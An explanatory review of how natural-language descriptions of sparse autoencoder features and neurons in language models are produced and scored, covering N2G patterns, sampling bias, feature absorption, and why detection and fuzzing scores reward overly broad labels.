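3. Replace each important token with likely substitutes from DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts missing words. Keep the new text only if the activation is at least half what it was.
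4. Turn each text into a pattern in which important tokens must match exactly and unimportant ones can be anything. Join all the patterns with "or".

N2G could recover D2 from a single context. Suppose it starts with "They said it won't stop", and "won't" is a single token. The feature is inactive on "stop" alone, so N2G restores "won't". Replacing "won't" with padding turns the feature off, so this token is important. DistilBERT's substitutes for it might be "don't", "can't" and "will". Of these, only "don't" activates the feature, so the final pattern is "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

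N2G therefore relies on negative examples even though it starts with positive ones. Here, "stop" alone rules out D4 and D5, and "can't stop" rules out D3. N2G can also use "or" freely without merely listing its examples, because it can test each new alternative on the neuron before adding it.

N2G can also partly correct for biased selection. If the strongest contexts all contain "don't", N2G will still find "won't" as long as DistilBERT predicts it as a substitute and the activation is at least half as strong as with "don't". If the activation is below half, N2G rejects "won't" and ends up with D1.

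Foote and colleagues built patterns for all 18,432 neurons in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics card. They tested the patterns on the other half of the top 20 texts, counting a neuron as active on a token if its activation was above half its maximum. They compared N2G with two simple lookup tables. One predicts activation on any token that activated the neuron before, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

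| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

Looking up the token alone is too broad, like describing the "stop" feature as "any 'stop'". Also requiring the five preceding tokens is close to listing the examples, so it misses most activations. N2G balances breadth and specificity better, but its precision is still low in the last layer. Precision on ordinary text is probably lower than the reported figures, since every test text was among the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly.

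*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the method, attributes the loss of precision in later layers to patterns that generalise too far and miss details of the context. The procedure has at least two weaknesses that could cause this. It treats a token as unimportant if the neuron still activates when padding replaces it, although some real word in the same place might turn the neuron off. Deleting words from text that activates a neuron also can't reveal what suppresses it. If the "stop" feature were inactive inside quotation marks, for instance, activating contexts would have no quotation marks around "won't stop", and N2G would never add them.

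### N2G on SAE features

Gao and colleagues used an improved version of N2G on SAE features in GPT-2 small. They wanted to measure precision, which they found extremely expensive when GPT-4 predicted the activations. They built each pattern from a random sample of up to 16 texts with non-zero activation, rather than from the strongest examples, and used another 16 to measure recall. They also padded the start of each text to check whether the feature depended on the token's position.

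Random sampling makes a pattern much less likely to miss a common case. The phrase "won't stop" appears in 40% of activating contexts, so the chance that 16 random ones would all lack it is only 0.03%. But the steps that Gao and colleagues list don't include trying substitute words, so a word missing from the sample will also be missing from the pattern. A word that appears in 5% of activating contexts has a 44% chance of being missed this way.

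The patterns suited some features much better than others. The pattern for one feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the pattern for another scored only 0.06 and 0.05. In general, N2G worked better for SAEs with more features in total and fewer active at once. Gao and colleagues also replaced the SAE's activations with the patterns' predictions, then measured how well GPT-2 could still predict text. The patterns accounted for more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens did. Gao and colleagues cautioned that N2G can capture only very simple patterns, and hoped for more expressive methods that also took little compute to test.

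Descriptions in English remain the standard despite N2G, as van der Ben and colleagues noted. N2G needed a complicated graph of specific tokens to describe a neuron that responded to software licensing, which English can express in two words. However, N2G tests its patterns on the neuron as it builds them, while the standard explainer writes its description without running any tests. Newer agents try to combine the two approaches by writing descriptions in English and then testing them on new text.

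## How descriptions written from activating examples go wrong

A description that an explainer writes without running tests can be too broad or too narrow. It can also name something that usually accompanies the cause of the activation instead of the cause itself, or give one meaning to a feature that has several. All four errors occur in published labels, sometimes two in the same label.

### Four errors in real labels

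A feature in Gemma 2 9B activates in passages about food, often leftovers. When Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer a random sample of the activating contexts, it produced a label about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". Almost any English sentence fits this label, and its accuracy in a detection test was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. When they showed the explainer the strongest examples instead, it produced a label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89.

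For another feature in the same model, the label written from the strongest examples was too narrow. It described buffers that separate or protect things, and its accuracy was 0.74. The feature also activates on "buff" and on "Buffy", the title character of a television series. A label written from a sample of the whole range of activations also mentioned these words, and its accuracy was 0.93.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) gives an example of a label that names a correlate instead of the cause. Neuronpedia labels one feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that it also activates on "coffin", and concluded that it responds to the token "coff". In most text "coff" is part of "coffee", so typical activating examples fit both descriptions equally well. A label like this can have high precision and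 recall on a corpus but fail on text that contains only one of the cause and the correlate. FlashFill's count of slashes in web links had the same weakness.

A unit can have several meanings. For example, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a unit in GPT-2 XL that activates on quantities and periods of time, on personal experiences or opinions, and on indefinite articles. A correct description of this unit has to join these meanings with "or". A label with a single theme will usually be too narrow because it leaves some of them out, or too broad because it is vague enough to cover them all.

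SAEs should make such features rarer but may not eliminate them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses a simplified model to argue that an SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately by combining concepts into shared features if those concepts occur together often enough.

It is also hard to count a unit's meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split draft descriptions into separate conditions, then grouped similar conditions and counted each group as one meaning. Among the neurons that activated most often, it found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and just over two in two smaller models. But some of these may be different guesses at how broad a single meaning is. For example, one neuron's three descriptions were roughly nested, like D1, D2 and D3: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns with a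 notable institution or event, and any town in the world.

### Strong examples and ordinary examples

The strongest examples gave the better label for the food feature but the worse one for the buffer feature. To see which result is more typical, Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing the 40 examples on more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 non-activating contexts and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. The table gives the median scores.

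| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Middle half of detection scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62–0.82 |
| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Sample from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.64–0.85 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.58 |

The medians differ only slightly, but the labels made different kinds of errors. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating contexts but missed more of the weaker activations. All labels were less accurate on weak activations, though accuracy fell less for those written from wider samples. The wider samples sometimes produced labels that were too broad, as with the food feature. EleutherAI had already found in GPT-2 that the strongest examples lead to narrow labels.

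The "stop" feature shows how both errors can arise. If every "don't stop" context activates it more strongly than any "won't stop" context, the 40 strongest examples will point to D1. D1 is right for all 120 "don't stop" contexts, which fill the top 60% of the range, but wrong for all 80 "won't stop" contexts below them.

A random sample of 40 would almost certainly rule out D1. But if the explainer then switches to D3, recall rises from 0.60 to 1 while precision falls from 1 to 0.40. With D4, precision falls to 0.04. D2 also fits the examples and has precision and recall of 1, so this trade-off isn't inevitable.

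Whether a description is correct also depends on the activation threshold. Paulo and colleagues gave weak and strong activations equal weight in their tests, which lowers the score of a label that fits only the strong ones. With a higher threshold, "buffers" might be the correct description and "Buffy" a negative example.

Showing the explainer more examples helped only a little. The median detection score was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. Using a better explainer also made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75, and human labels for 100 features scored 0.74, the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B. This would be expected if the examples fit several descriptions, because even a skilled reader would then have to guess. But it could also mean that many features have no simple description, or that the scorer limited the scores.

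### Different meanings on different corpora

The examples also depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed how much this can matter in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT, an early language model from Google, represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron's activation and looked for patterns in the ten sentences where it was highest.

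Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one corpus would have found a clear pattern.

This neuron was not unusual. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora.

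In Gold's terms, each corpus provides a text for only part of the activating set. A learner that reads only Quora questions can at best identify the part of A that occurs on Quora. Similarly, if song lyrics contained only "don't stop" and weather reports only "won't stop", each corpus would support a different and overly narrow description of the "stop" feature.

However, this is only part of the explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other. With a single threshold for both corpora, all the top sentences from the weaker one could fall outside A and so not be positive examples.

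The annotators found patterns just as often (82%) for random directions, which nobody had reason to think represented a concept. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Because ten such sentences are not independent draws from A, they support a narrow description much less strongly than the size principle would suggest. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

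Later work on SAEs is somewhat more encouraging. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B whose label, based on a dataset about hallucination, also fit its strongest activations in 10,000 samples of chat. But this was a single feature, and the check covered only strong activations. Paulo and colleagues got similar median detection scores, 0.74 and 0.76, with two corpora, although this doesn't show that the labels agreed.

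The choice of corpus had a larger effect on which features Paulo and colleagues could describe at all. In their sample of 10 million tokens, an average of 15% of the features in their larger Gemma SAEs never activated. With a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never activated.

Rewording a text can also change which features activate. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares sentences with their paraphrases in Gemma 3 27B. Of the features that activated on either version, an average of 63% activated on both. Features therefore seem to largely track meaning, but a label that mentions only meaning will be wrong for some of the features that a paraphrase turns off.

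### New texts that resemble the examples

A label can fit every activating example on every corpus and still be too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by measuring how often features activate on new texts that resemble their activating examples. For each feature, they collected 15 activating snippets from 2 million tokens, taking the ten strongest and sampling five more with a preference for stronger activations. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote ten similar texts without seeing any description of the feature. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these texts that activate it.

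If the snippets suggest a description D and the new texts are typical of texts that fit D, sensitivity estimates the precision of D, which is the fraction of texts fitting D that activate the feature. Low sensitivity then means that D, the natural reading of the examples, is too broad.

Most features in a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity. But 82 (6%) of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

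A label can look accurate despite low sensitivity because random test texts rarely include the cases where it fails. Suppose the label for the "stop" feature is D3, which covers every activating context. Only 300 of the 312,300 inactive contexts contain "stop" after another negated auxiliary, so a random sample of 100 would include 0.1 of them on average. D3 would look almost perfect, although the feature activates in only 40% of the contexts it covers. A language model imitating the examples is much more likely to produce "can't stop" and expose the error.

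Tian and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They thought this was because the labels were sometimes too general.

The generated texts could have failed to activate the feature because they were poor imitations of the activating examples. To check, human annotators, including one of the authors, compared 102 texts with activating examples without knowing each text's source. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the real activating texts as indistinguishable.

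This is good evidence that the imitations were close, but it doesn't show that the features are irregular. Like the language model, the annotators saw only activating examples. After reading several cases of "don't stop" and "won't stop", they might well have judged "can't stop" indistinguishable, even if the feature follows a simple rule that excludes it. Low sensitivity can mean either that A has arbitrary gaps or that it has a simple boundary that positive examples don't reveal.

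Sensitivity fell as SAEs grew. For Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same decline across seven SAE designs in a separate collection. At a given size, sensitivity was also lower when fewer features were active at once. These results exclude rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The second exclusion removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, so the averages mostly describe simpler features.

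### Feature absorption

One known cause of arbitrary gaps is *feature absorption*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on most tokens beginning with the letter S, detecting them with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. Yet it doesn't activate on "short". A different feature, specific to variants of that word, activates instead.

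The SAE's training objective encourages this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the token "short", the model's activations contain s + w. With a separate feature for each direction, the SAE needs two activations of 1, which gives an activation penalty of 2λ. It could instead turn off the "starts with S" feature and use a single feature in the direction (s + w)/√2, with an activation of √2. The reconstruction is equally good, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. In an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations, using one feature instead of two frees one of the k places.

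Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped activating on examples that contained both.

They also found evidence that the "short" feature had taken over part of the other feature's role in Gemma. Turning off the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

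The feature then activates on something like "words that start with S, except 'short' and perhaps others", and the exceptions depend on which other features the SAE has learned. No positive example contradicts the simpler label "starts with S". The absence of "short" from a random sample is also weak evidence of an exception, because 40 examples could easily miss a word that rare even if the feature did activate on it.

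Kim and colleagues note that such features appear to have a single meaning when evaluated one at a time, so this kind of evaluation doesn't reveal the problem. Chanin and colleagues could detect it because they knew the first letter of every token and could look for tokens on which the feature should have activated but didn't.

The "stop" feature could have arisen in the same way. If an SAE had separate features for phrases such as "can't stop" and "didn't stop", they could absorb part of a general D3 feature and leave only D2.

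Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer features active at once. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity under the same two conditions. Absorption may therefore explain part of the decline in sensitivity, but neither group measured how much.

### An independent check of published labels

Ronge and colleagues checked a range of published labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written for features in SAEs covering all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the features' activations on short texts, then strengthened or weakened features to see how the model's output changed.

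Several labels described their features well. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though not on "ristretto" or "crema". Features for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also matched their labels.

Some labels written from activating examples did not fit their features. A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on exposure in photography, so its label was too narrow. Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", didn't activate on "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison". This label is both too broad and too narrow, apparently because the feature responds to phrases such as "cup of" and "drank". A feature with a label about climate change activated on 97% of all tokens. That label may describe the strongest activations, but if every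 activation above zero counts, its recall must be very low.

The labels also distinguished poorly between features. Five features in one layer had labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. After they adjusted for differences in scale, the matching feature had the highest total activation for only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls this collision.

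Ronge and colleagues picked their examples, so their results don't give an overall error rate, but they show that a few well-chosen texts can expose mistakes in published labels. More recent labels have problems too. *Follow the Features* (2026) checked Neuronpedia for four features from Gemma Scope 2, a newer set of SAEs, and found both a label and activating examples for only one. Those examples were mostly spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which didn't clearly fit the label.

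### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Some descriptions may fail because the feature activates on inputs with no obvious pattern but has a simple effect on what the model writes next. EleutherAI found such a feature in Pythia, a small language model. It activates on assorted function words and punctuation. The explainer found no pattern in these examples, but the words that the feature made more likely included "her", "she" and "herself".

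The "coff" feature might be similar. It is in one of the last layers, and weakening it led the model to write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. "Makes words beginning with 'coff' more likely" could be a better description than any account of its inputs.

Paulo and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call intervention scoring. They strengthened a feature while the model generated text, then measured how much that text raised the probability another model assigned to the feature's description. Intervention scores were slightly higher for features with low fuzzing scores, and they were also higher in later layers. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining input-based and output-based methods gave the best results on both kinds of test.

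This reply probably explains some poor labels, but it can't explain them all. The buffer feature had a good input description, which the explainer produced when given a wider sample. "Starts with S" is also a clear concept, and the problem there is a gap in the activating set.

A feature with a simple effect still activates on a particular set of inputs. Paulo and colleagues found that their "reputation" feature activates where the next word is likely to concern reputation. This describes the feature's inputs, but applying the description requires predicting what the model will write. The explainer may never produce such a description, and if it doesn't, more positive examples would help little. An auditor who wants to know when a feature activates will also need more than a description of its effects.

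Descriptions of a feature's effects can also be unreliable. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened a feature for tennis, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger push produced tennis. Explainers can lack negative examples here too. Paulo and colleagues showed theirs only the tokens whose probability rose most. The missing evidence is already available, because each intervention changes the probability of every token in the vocabulary, including those the feature makes less likely.

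## Why the usual scores miss descriptions that are too broad

Labels that are far too broad can get nearly perfect scores, mainly because activating contexts are very rare in ordinary text but make up half or more of a typical test.

Suppose a researcher uses detection to score D4, "any 'stop'", on 100 contexts that activate the "stop" feature and 100 random contexts that don't. D4 covers all 100 activating contexts. Only about 1.5% of the non-activating contexts in the invented corpus contain "stop", so D4 wrongly covers just one or two of the random 100. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is about 99%, but its precision in the whole corpus is only 4%.

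The table gives the expected results for all five descriptions, assuming that the scorer applies each one perfectly.

| Description | Random negatives wrongly covered, of 100 | Balanced accuracy | Precision in the corpus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D1: after "don't" | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| D2: after "don't" or "won't" | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| D3: after any negated auxiliary | 0.1 | 99.95% | 40% |
| D4: any "stop" | 1.5 | 99.2% | 4% |
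| D5: any text | 100 | 50% | 0.064% |

Only one of the three descriptions that are too broad, "any text", gets a low score. D4 is wrong about 96% of the contexts it covers, yet it scores 19 points higher than D1, which is right about every context it covers.

### The effect of rarity

Let r be a description's recall, q the share of non-activating contexts that it wrongly covers, and π the share of all contexts that activate the feature. Then

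precision = rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π))

balanced accuracy = (1 + r − q) / 2

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on π, so it is the same for common and rare features, but precision depends heavily on π. For D4, r is 1 and q is 0.0154, which gives a precision of 98.5% in the test, where π is 0.5, and 4% in the corpus, where π is 0.00064.

The gap between balanced accuracy and precision widens as features get rarer. If a description has perfect recall and wrongly covers 1% of non-activating contexts, its balanced accuracy is 99.5% however rare the feature is. Its precision is 50% for a feature that activates in 1% of contexts, 9% at 0.1%, and 1% at 0.01%. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that scores biased towards recall would become less adequate as SAEs grew and their features became sparser and more specific.

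A small random sample may also include none of the texts that a description gets wrong. There is a 21% chance that none of the 100 random negatives contains "stop", in which case D4 gets a perfect score. With 20 random negatives, the number EleutherAI used, the chance is 73%. D3's error is much harder to detect, because a researcher would need about 3,100 random negatives for a 95% chance of including at least one "can't stop" or similar phrase.

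These scores also reward broad descriptions when the describer is unsure. Writing D4 when D2 is correct lowers balanced accuracy by less than one point, but writing D2 when D4 is correct lowers it by 48 points, because D2 then misses 96% of the activating contexts. A describer therefore maximizes their expected score by writing D4 unless they are at least 98% sure of D2. Jordan McCann similarly predicts in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that selecting explainers by such scores will favour generic descriptions.

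The choice of positives can also hide a description that is too narrow. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection using top-activating texts as positives and random texts as negatives. If the top texts for the "stop" feature all contained "don't", D1 would also get a perfect score, and only "any text" would score much below 100%.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the scores of individual features were unreliable. When they redrew the activating examples, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores for one model and 7% for another. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another no more, or barely more, than chance would predict. Researchers who keep only high-scoring features may therefore not be selecting those with the best descriptions.

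Easy negatives may also help explain why poor SAEs score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that partly random baselines scored 0.87 on the usual interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that the top sentences for random directions in BERT usually shared a pattern. A description of such a pattern can easily separate those sentences from random text, even if the model doesn't use the direction.

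### Simulation and fuzzing

Simulation scoring on activating text alone cannot show that D4 is too broad. A typical activating context has one active token, "stop", and 31 inactive ones. D2, D3 and D4 all predict exactly this pattern, so if every activation is equally strong, each has a correlation of 1 with the real activations. D1 misses the "won't stop" contexts, so its correlation is 0.77.

For a rare feature that is either on or off, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall), with both measured on the tokens in the test. Activating text contains almost no tokens that D4 wrongly covers, so precision looks perfect. Adding 100 random non-activating contexts lowers D4's correlation only to 0.99, but over the whole corpus it would be 0.20.

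Fuzzing has a similar weakness. In EleutherAI's version, all 70 test texts activated the feature, and the researchers marked random non-activating tokens in 20 of them. Those tokens would almost never be "stop", so a scorer could reject them as easily with D4 as with D2. EleutherAI suggested replacing the activating tokens with synonyms that do not activate the feature, or changing relevant words in the context before marking the tokens. Either change could turn activating texts into near negatives.

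### Texts written from the description

In another test, generation scoring, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the score is the share of those texts that activate the feature. A model asked for texts containing "stop" will probably write about bus stops and stop signs as well as "don't stop", so D4 should score poorly.

EleutherAI tried this with 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, asking a model to write ten texts for each. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the texts did not activate the feature. The researchers thought some descriptions might leave out essential context, but the model might also have failed to write suitable texts.

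*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that were too broad. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it at all. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the Dart programming language and specific objects in its code, activated it strongly. The other label was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show the benefits of a new explainer, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

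Generation scoring estimates precision on the texts a model writes, which may differ from those in a corpus. It is also a poor measure of recall. D1 would get a perfect score, because every "don't stop" text activates the feature. EleutherAI noted that even with D4, the model might write "don't stop" but never "won't stop".

### Negatives that resemble the positives

A researcher can make detection harder by choosing negatives that resemble the activating texts. Suppose 50 of the 100 negatives contain "stop" after another negated auxiliary, 30 contain some other "stop", and 20 contain phrases such as "don't start". D3 then has a balanced accuracy of 75% and D4 60%, while D1 stays at 80% and D2 at 100%. D2 now scores clearly higher than the other descriptions, whereas with random negatives it scored barely higher than D3 and D4.

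*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) presents a method that uses similarity to find close negative sentences. These sentences were better at showing that descriptions were wrong, and they exposed biases in existing methods. McCann summarises the main problem as a bias towards recall.

Ma and colleagues found that existing descriptions were often too broad and ignored features with several meanings, so they also changed how explainers write descriptions. Their format divides a description into components. For a feature that responds to month names and to "stop" after a negation, this would let a researcher reject or narrow one component without discarding the other. They combined the format with an explainer that refines descriptions step by step in a tree, and found that both the format and the explainer improved descriptions.

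A follow-up, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to features that seem to represent reasoning. It argues that these features may instead respond to cues that usually accompany reasoning, and tests this by inserting tokens into texts and by having a language model look for counterexamples. Random negatives would be a poor test because few random texts contain the cues without the reasoning.

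### Negatives from similar features

An SAE can help find near negatives. If two features have similar directions inside the model, texts that activate one may be hard to tell apart from texts that activate the other. For each feature, EleutherAI found the ten features with the most similar directions and used their top ten activating texts as the negatives. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, then rose again as the researchers used less similar features.

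This suggests that the descriptions were too broad, but EleutherAI pointed out a flaw in the test. Similar features often activate on the same texts, and the researchers had not removed these shared texts from the negatives. Some of the supposed negatives were therefore probably positives, and a correct description would lose points for covering them.

We can estimate how common such overlap would have to be to explain the whole drop. If a share s of the supposed negatives actually activate the feature, and the scorer otherwise does as well as on random text, balanced accuracy becomes

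(1 + (1 − s)(r − q)) / 2

For overlap alone to explain the fall from 80% to 55%, s would have to be 83%. That seems unlikely, but EleutherAI didn't measure the overlap.

The harder test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem because its negative texts are all ones on which the feature under test is inactive. The researchers sampled 100 features from one SAE for each of eight models. They had Qwen2.5-32B write the descriptions and Mistral Small score them, then swapped roles. The score is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating text above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

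| Model | Qwen explains: random negatives | Qwen explains: harder negatives | Mistral explains: random negatives | Mistral explains: harder negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
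| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The harder negatives lowered every score. When Qwen wrote the descriptions, the average fell from 0.79 to 0.68, which removed about two fifths of the margin over chance. The harder negatives also changed comparisons between models. Descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features scored 0.08 higher than those of GPT-2 features against random negatives, but the two sets scored the same against harder ones.

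These descriptions still did better than chance, unlike EleutherAI's. Removing the overlapping texts probably helped. The SAEs were also much smaller, with about 3,000 features for GPT-2 compared with EleutherAI's 131,000, so even the most similar features may be fairly different.

Negatives taken from similar features depend on which features the SAE has learned. If no other feature activates on "can't stop", this method may never supply a "can't stop" text. Searching for similar sentences could find one. It would also help with the feature that Neuronpedia labelled "references to coffee". If that feature really responds to "coff", a text about espresso would resemble its positives but not activate it, which would show that the label is too broad. But no negative example could show that the label also misses "coffin".

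### Labels shared by many features

McCann measured how often different features had the same label among 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for a project called Sparse Feature Circuits. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

McCann measured how well a label identifies its feature. If N features share a set of labels and label a applies to nₐ of them, a label provides on average

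log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

bits of information about which feature it belongs to. The first term is the number of bits needed to pick out one feature, which is 9.50 for 722 features. The second is the uncertainty that remains after reading the label, which is 2.85 bits here, so the labels provide 6.65. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of it.

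A label shared by several features isn't necessarily too broad. If two features have the same activating set, one label can be exactly right for both as a classifier. Features in different layers could plausibly have the same activating set, for example if the model detects plural nouns early on and passes that information forward. Of the 106 labels that applied to more than one feature, 60 appeared in at least two layers. McCann acknowledges that some of this repetition may reflect how the model works.

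But if the activating sets differ, the shared label must be wrong for at least one of the features. The experts' notes suggest this often happened. The experts describe some "plural nouns" features as active in algebra or in scientific contexts, and others as active in several languages. A feature limited to algebra doesn't activate on most plural nouns, so its label is too broad in the same way as "any 'stop'".

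A label shared by several features in a single layer may also be too broad. Ten features in the same part of the same layer had the label "she". An SAE is unlikely to learn ten features that activate on exactly the same examples, so these probably respond to different uses of the word. If they divided its occurrences equally, the label would have a precision of 10% for each feature.

The experts' sample probably exaggerates how often labels repeat across an SAE. The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, so the features were far from random. McCann expects automated labels to repeat even more, because explainers see fewer activations and write similarly short phrases, but he didn't test this. On the other hand, he misses some repeats because he counts labels as different if their wording differs at all, such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases).

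Detection scoring tests each feature separately, so it cannot show that several features share a label. McCann's simplest correction is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This seems too crude because it penalises a correct label when the same label also fits a feature in another layer. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by rewording the label.

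### Discrimination scoring

McCann also proposes *discrimination scoring*, which tests whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones. To score the description of feature f:

1. Find the k other features whose activating sets overlap most with that of f. The measure is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate either.
2. For each similar feature g, choose pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
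3. Have a language model use the description of f to estimate how likely each text is to activate f.
4. Count the share of pairs in which the text that really activates f gets the higher estimate.

For example, suppose another feature activates on "stop" after "can't" or "won't". A pair would contain one "don't stop" text and one "can't stop" text. Given D2, the language model picks the right text every time. D3 and D4 cover both texts equally well, so the model can only guess, which gives a score of about 0.5.

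D1 also gets a perfect score here because none of the pairs includes "won't stop", which activates both features. Discrimination scoring therefore can't replace a test of recall, and McCann recommends using it alongside the existing scores.

The method also fails in an important case, when the similar feature g activates on every text that activates the "stop" feature f. This happens if g activates on "stop" after any negated auxiliary. Step 2 is then impossible because no text activates f without g. One could instead pair a text that activates both features with one that activates only g. D2 would pass this test and D3 would fail.

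McCann did not run discrimination scoring on real features. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, it would take roughly 32 times as much computation as detection. The results would depend on how the researcher defined similarity.

### What counts as a fair set of negatives

The right negatives depend on how someone will use the description. Suppose an auditor relies on D4 for the "stop" feature. Whenever the feature activates, the auditor can correctly conclude that the text contains "stop". But if the auditor takes an inactive feature to mean that "stop" is absent, they will be wrong in 4,800 of the 5,000 contexts that contain it. To measure how often this error would occur in ordinary text, the auditor needs a representative sample of that text. Someone who wants to predict how the feature responds when "won't stop" becomes "can't stop" needs near negatives.

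A score on near negatives can make a description look more or less precise than it is in the corpus. In the invented near-negative test, D4 covered 100 activating contexts and 80 negatives, a precision of 56%, although its precision in the corpus is 4%. If the feature were instead inactive in 10 of the 200 contexts that D2 covers, because those 10 are song titles, D2 would have a precision of 95% in the corpus. But its balanced accuracy would be 50% if all the near negatives came from song titles with "don't stop" or "won't stop".

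Near negatives are still useful for comparing descriptions, as long as every description is tested on the same ones. A researcher should choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on whether a particular description fails on them, since almost any imperfect description would score very badly if tested only on its failures. They should also check how close each activation is to the threshold, because an error on a text just below it may reflect the choice of threshold more than a flaw in the description.

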